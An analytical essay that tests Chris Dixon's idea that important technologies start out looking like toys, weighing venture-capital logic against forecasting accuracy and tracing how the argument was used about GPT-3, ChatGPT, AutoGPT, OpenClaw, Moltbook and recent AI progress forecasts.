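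In October 2026, his fund dropped "crypto" from its name and became a16z Frontier, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Venture giant Andreessen Horowitz drops ‘crypto’ from name of blockchain fund*. It will now back AI and robotics as well as crypto. Only five months earlier, according to Huxiu, a spokesperson had said the fund was 100% focused on crypto founders. The change is weak evidence about blockchains themselves, since AI was already attracting most of the world's venture money.

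Another problem, which Woodall noticed, is that many leading crypto products seemed designed to look like toys, with cartoon apes and blocky virtual worlds. Once people believe that toys win, founders have a reason to make their products look like toys, and doing so is easy. If half of the 495 failures that nobody called toys in the worked example had adopted the look and been called toys, the chance of success for a technology with that label would drop from 1.6% to about 1.1%, close to the base rate.

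### Why the rule suits investors

A venture investor can do well with a sign this weak because the most they can lose on a company is their stake, while a success can return it many times over. Investors call this the Babe Ruth effect, after the baseball player who hit many home runs but also struck out often. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, illustrated it with records from Horsley Bridge, which had invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6% of the investments had produced about 60% of the returns. The best funds lost money on their investments more often than good funds did, but they made up for it with bigger wins. Their investments that returned more than ten times the stake averaged almost 70 times, compared with around 20 for good funds.

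The invented numbers show how much this changes the value of the label. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of the 503 toys, makes 70 times the stake on each success and loses everything on the rest. The 8 successes return $560 million on $503 million, a profit of 11%. The same bet on all 1,000 technologies would return $700 million on $1 billion, a heavy loss. So the label turns a losing strategy into a profitable one, even though 98% of the bets still fail. (A multiple of 70 is generous, since it is the average for the best investments of the best funds.)

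Ideas that other people dismiss may also be cheap to invest in, which gives investors another reason to like them. a16z's *12 Things I Learned from Chris Dixon about Startups* explains that extraordinary profits are unlikely if everyone loves an idea. An investor therefore gains from other people's scorn even if it is unrelated to whether the technology will work, while a forecaster doesn't benefit from the lower price.

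Dixon's own record fits this pattern. Fortune (2024) lists the crypto exchange Coinbase, the virtual reality company Oculus and the drone startup Airware among his early investments. Meta later bought Oculus, while Airware folded in 2018. Forbes ranked him first among the world's venture investors in 2022, the year he made his prediction about the internet giants. His success as an investor does not show that the prediction was right, because his returns did not depend on most of his expectations coming true.

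Someone who needs accurate probabilities has to count both kinds of error. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, averages the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave each of the 503 toys a 50% chance would score 0.25, while one who gave each a 1.6% chance would score about 0.016. A company that retrained its staff for every toy would make a mistake similar to the first forecaster's. It would pay to retrain them for 495 failures, and the benefit of being ready for the 8 successes would be unlikely to cover the cost.

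## How has the argument been used about GPT models, chatbots and AI agents?

Language models produce text by predicting the next word. Since at least 2020, some people have dismissed them as toys, and others have replied that important technologies often look like toys at first. Few of the replies name Dixon. The clearest exceptions are a July 2020 podcast from Dixon's firm and a February 2026 newsletter. Dixon himself has classed AI differently, as a technology whose importance most people can see early on.

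### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 but at first held back the full model because it feared that people would flood the web with fake news. Other people played with GPT-2, and Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* lists a June 2019 post about cat names it generated.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. The data scientist Max Woolf recalled on the blog minimaxir (2020) that there was little hype until a tweet by Sharif Shameem went viral and venture capitalists noticed. Another early user, Arram Sabeti, tweeted that playing with GPT-3 "feels like seeing the future". *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, which quoted Sabeti, also called the model "completely mindless" and said it would not bring true intelligence any closer.

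Woolf had used GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write joke tweets, and estimated that 5–10% of GPT-2's were usable, compared with 30–40% of GPT-3's. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2020), Woolf concluded that a failure rate of 60–70% was "patently unsuitable for a production application". That was a fair verdict on the product, but by Woolf's estimates the share of usable jokes had risen at least threefold from one model to the next, which would have mattered more to someone asking where the technology was going.

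In a podcast episode from the same month, *16 Minutes on the News #37* (Chen and Chokshi, 2020), the host, Sonal Chokshi, said that some of the most important technologies start out looking like a toy, and credited Dixon with paraphrasing the idea from Christensen. Chokshi added that many researchers were insisting GPT-3 was *not* a toy. The guest, Frank Chen, thought it felt like one, because people were having fun with it and some of the results were "comically bad".

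Chen didn't treat this as evidence either way. Chen was impressed that GPT-3 could add and subtract two-digit numbers after learning only from text, although it failed with four digits. Chen thought it was too early to tell whether anyone could build a company on it. If it did work, Chen expected Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu and Tencent to sell rival services, which would suggest that they had not dismissed the technology.

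### ChatGPT

The best-known use of the word "toy" came a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 7 December, The Atlantic published Ian Bogost's *ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think* (2022) with the subheading "Treat it like a toy, not a tool". An editor may have written the subheading, but it fits the essay. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, Bogost calls language models "aesthetic instruments rather than epistemological ones" and compares them to a strange synthesizer on which people can play text. Bogost also passed off some of the chatbot's writing as his own in the essay, then called the trick "a tired trope" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *ChatGPT Is a Smart Computer’s Impression of a Know-It-All*).

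So Bogost was mainly advising people how to use ChatGPT, and in December 2022 he was right to tell them to play with it but not trust its facts. When someone asked what colour to paint the Royal Marines' uniforms in a Napoleonic battle scene, for example, ChatGPT recommended dark blue, but the uniforms were red. His advice doesn't imply that such a product will stay unreliable.

The New Republic did make a forecast, calling ChatGPT "a diverting way to spend a few minutes" and saying of such applications that "there's no evidence they'll ever amount to much more" than a fun new tool. The article was answering Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, who had compared AI to the printing press. It objected that such predictions relied on massive future leaps, and cited Google search as a precedent, since search had improved very quickly and then hardly changed for years. This is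 a much better argument than calling something a toy, because it is about how the technology will improve and later events can prove it wrong. The figures below show that they have.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had been more specific on 22 November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, when he explained why voice assistants like Alexa didn't use large language models. The models made too many errors, he said, and nobody knew how to stop them from making things up or how to turn their sentences reliably into actions such as switching on a light. He thought a version reliable enough for millions of homes was "a long, long way away". Observers could at least check whether anyone removed these obstacles.

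Soon after Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, the technology commentator Robert Scoble gave the standard reply in The Cognitive Revolution's *Scouting the AI Revolution*: "it's not where are you today. It's how fast is it improving." This is nearly the question Dixon proposed in 2021. But Scoble then asked how many more updates ChatGPT would need before it was perfect, which assumes that the remaining errors will go away at the same rate as the early ones.

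Some early coverage took ChatGPT seriously. The Atlantic ran "The College Essay Is Dead" the day before Bogost's piece, and the New York Post reported that ChatGPT could eliminate Google within two years, though Google is still here. Many statements from December 2022 now look foolish, some because they dismissed ChatGPT and others because they overestimated it.

In *The AI Summer* (2024), Benedict Evans warned that language models might be a trap because, unlike the toys in Dixon's examples, they look like finished products when they aren't. Hundreds of millions of people had tried ChatGPT, but most hadn't come back. An early telephone was obviously crude, so buyers knew it still needed improvement. A chatbot answers any question in fluent prose from the first day, which hides its errors and the work still needed to fit it to a particular job. People can therefore overrate it at first and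 then underrate it after one bad answer.

### AutoGPT

In spring 2023 several programmers tried to overcome Marcus's last obstacle by writing programs around GPT-4. The best known was AutoGPT, by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards. A user gave it a goal, and it had GPT-4 write a list of tasks, put them in order and carry them out with tools such as a web browser. It kept notes in an external memory so it could check its progress and add new tasks. This made it an early AI agent, a language model set up to carry out tasks by itself with software tools.

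Reviewers were interested in these agents but unimpressed by the results. Fortune (2023) said that BabyAGI, a program similar to AutoGPT, was "not Skynet in diapers" but still an important addition. Tom's Hardware called such agents "more proofs of concept than useful utilities". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT* that the program had accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he conceded that some people found it handy for market research. AutoGPT strayed from its tasks, went round in loops and left work unfinished.

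Mowshowitz still wrote, "Woe to those who don't extrapolate here." Unlike Scoble, Mowshowitz listed what would get better even if the underlying models didn't: memory, focus, plug-ins, task ranking and the ways for a person to steer. Mowshowitz also responded to a serious objection from the writer Sarah Constantin, who thought truly dangerous agents would need a causal model of the world and goals that stayed stable as that model changed, and who did not expect either in the 2020s. Mowshowitz thought years of tinkering by the whole internet would probably be enough.

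AI agents took longer to take off than the excitement of April 2023 suggested. At the end of 2024, the journalist John Battelle predicted that 2025 would not be the year they did, and in *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?* (2026) he judged that prediction correct. His reason was that agents couldn't serve their users while depending on the big technology companies' existing business models. This resembles the condition Dixon added in 2024, that a disruptive product must conflict with how incumbents make money. By March 2026, Battelle thought agents were everywhere.

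### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw was the agent that changed Battelle's mind. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 to manage calendars, summarise emails and send reminders, and according to *Agents Unleashed* it became a sensation after a post on the site Hacker News in late January. Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, became famous at the same time. To add an agent to Moltbook, its owner sent it a set of instructions, the agent signed itself up, and the owner confirmed the account with a tweet. Willison gave an early count of 32,912 agents but only 3,130 posts, so most of the agents had probably not started a discussion.

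Moltbook got a more excited reception. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" seen recently, but Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* notes that the screenshots Karpathy was quoting turned out to be fake. Marcus told Mashable (2026), "It's not Skynet", and described it as machines mimicking people who tell fanciful stories. But Marcus also wanted to keep such agents off the web and away from the power grid, precautions that a harmless toy would not need. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* reported that Moltbook had already exposed millions of access tokens and thousands of users' email addresses.

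In *Raising a Special Little AI*, Packy McCormick (2026) described trying OpenClaw for a few minutes and finding it easier to open a weather app than to have an agent text the forecast. McCormick thought almost nothing people were showing off was useful. But McCormick agreed with Dixon's line about toys, and with his saying that what the smartest people do on weekends is what everyone else will do during the week in ten years, and concluded that "if this many people are captivated, there's something going on".

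This reverses the usual argument, because Dixon's essay is about products that people overlook, while McCormick was reasoning from how much people were talking about this one. Dixon's saying about weekends supports that inference better than his saying about toys. McCormick also had an unusual explanation for the interest. He guessed that people wanted to raise an AI of their own and show it off, much as they had with Tamagotchis, the digital pets that earned $150 million in their first seven months in the United States.

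OpenClaw and Moltbook both attracted plenty of enthusiasm in the same week, so enthusiasm could not have distinguished them. They differed more in their uses, as OpenClaw did errands for its owner, while Moltbook mostly gave owners something to watch. By March, according to Battelle, people in China were using OpenClaw, or "raising lobsters" as they called it, to automate almost anything they did on a computer. In November 2026, The New Stack's *OpenClaw at one* described a year of explosive growth. OpenClaw now has a foundation with its own chief architect and is trying to attract large businesses.

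Moltbook grew too, at least for a while. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. As among people, a few posts got most of the attention, though upvotes and the length of discussions were related differently. This makes Moltbook valuable to researchers, but the totals don't show how many agents still use it or whether their owners gain anything. In October a competing forum advertised itself as a better alternative to "Moltbook (Meta)", according to ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026). That label is weak evidence that Meta had taken over the site, and there is little sign that Moltbook is becoming as widely useful as OpenClaw.

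### Did Dixon misjudge AI?

*Inside-Out vs. Outside-In* (Dixon, 2020), published four months before OpenAI described GPT-3, divided new computing technologies into two kinds. Inside-out technologies begin in established institutions and need a lot of money and formal training, and people can usually see their value before they exist. Outside-in technologies begin with hobbyists and outsiders, and their value can stay unclear for years. Dixon classed machine learning, smartphones and cloud computing as inside-out, and social media and the web as outside-in. Dixon wrote that it wasn't hard to imagine that machines that learned to behave intelligently would be useful. Dixon's 2024 book makes the same contrast between AI and blockchains.

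Most dismissals of ChatGPT are compatible with Dixon's view that the goal of building a machine that can think was obviously valuable, even though they look like counterexamples. The New Republic complained that ChatGPT had no ideas and couldn't think critically, but it did not deny that a machine that could do these things would matter. People doubted that a text predictor would lead to such a machine.

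Dixon was also broadly right about the incumbents. Microsoft invested billions within months of ChatGPT's release. Google hesitated, but The Verge attributed this to "reputational risk" in a headline on 14 December 2022. Like Seagate with its 3.5-inch drive, Google was protecting an existing business. OpenClaw fits the outside-in description much better because it began as one developer's side project, though it depends on models that only well-funded laboratories could train. A product can therefore belong to both of Dixon's categories, depending on which layer one looks at.

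Dixon's view is weaker where it suggests that toy-like technologies are easier to underestimate than obvious ones. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of recent AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly. Nearly everyone in the comparison expected AI to progress, but most were badly wrong about how fast.

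Dixon expected AI's effects to come slowly. In *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z's Chris Dixon* (George and Dixon, 2025), he said the first phase, in which AI does existing jobs more cheaply, could last twenty years. The web took about twelve years to get from the Mosaic browser of 1993 to YouTube and Facebook. He also left open whether AI was disruptive or sustaining. Chatbots seemed to him to have weak network effects and low switching costs, so they might end up competing mainly on price.

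### How fast is it improving?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%.

If the agents' success rate kept rising by the same amount each month, it would reach 90% in about 13 months, or late 2027. If the odds of success kept multiplying at the same rate instead, it would take about 16 months. Two data points aren't enough to tell which projection is right, or whether either is. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so the figures understate the improvement if they assigned harder work as their trust grew, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at. Success also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs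 but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

Failure rates can hide progress, because people demand more of a technology as it improves. The 54% failure rate of these agents is similar to the 60–70% that Woolf reported for GPT-3 in 2020, but the agents were attempting work that would take a researcher a morning, while GPT-3 was writing joke tweets. During the excitement over GPT-3, Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the blockchain Ethereum, expected many jobs to move within 10 to 20 years to a workflow of "human describes; AI builds; human debugs". Something close to that was ordinary practice at OpenAI six years later.

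Todd asked the right question and was more bullish than most, but still underestimated how fast models would improve. Todd predicted that they would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. These results are strong evidence against The New Republic's comparison with Google search, but they cover a short period, and progress that has beaten forecasts can still slow down.

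### The case against extrapolating

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus long ago objected that arguments of this kind commit what he called the first-step fallacy, which is to assume that any improvement in a program is progress along a continuous path to real intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Melanie Mitchell revived the objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), and her examples included the excitement about GPT-3.

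Many AI researchers committed this fallacy. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could follow English instructions about coloured blocks on a simulated table, and they hoped to extend such programs to the rest of the world. They couldn't, because the programs worked only where a person had written down everything there was to know. SHRDLU was a toy in a different sense from Dixon's, because it worked well in a tiny world, whereas ChatGPT in 2022 worked unreliably across a very wide range of subjects. Reliability has turned out to be much easier to add than range was. Chen had noticed the difference in range in 2020, when one model could do many tasks that nobody had built it for.

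Since Mitchell wrote, language models have gone from failing at four-digit sums to scoring 94% on FrontierMath, so they have progressed much further than the objection suggested. This doesn't refute Dreyfus's logic, because progress in mathematics doesn't prove that the same methods will reach every human ability, and anyone who claims that they will still has to explain how. But the objection provides no way to predict where progress will end, and critics who relied on it to predict an early stop were wrong.

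Three years after ChatGPT's release, Marcus still thought it had fallen well short of its promise. The obstacles he named in 2022 have been only partly overcome. Agents now routinely turn sentences into actions, but they can't be relied on to work every time, and according to OpenAI's figures they fail at more than half of the longer research tasks.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. FrontierMath tests the first kind, which favours AI, so its score may be weak evidence of how soon AI will change management or teaching.

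Dixon had reached a similar view by 2025, when he named people and regulation as the likely bottleneck and estimated that regulated industries make up about 70% of the economy. As an example, he said he had wanted to use AI to produce the audiobook of *Read Write Own* in his own voice. The technology could already do this, but his publisher and Audible both banned AI narration.
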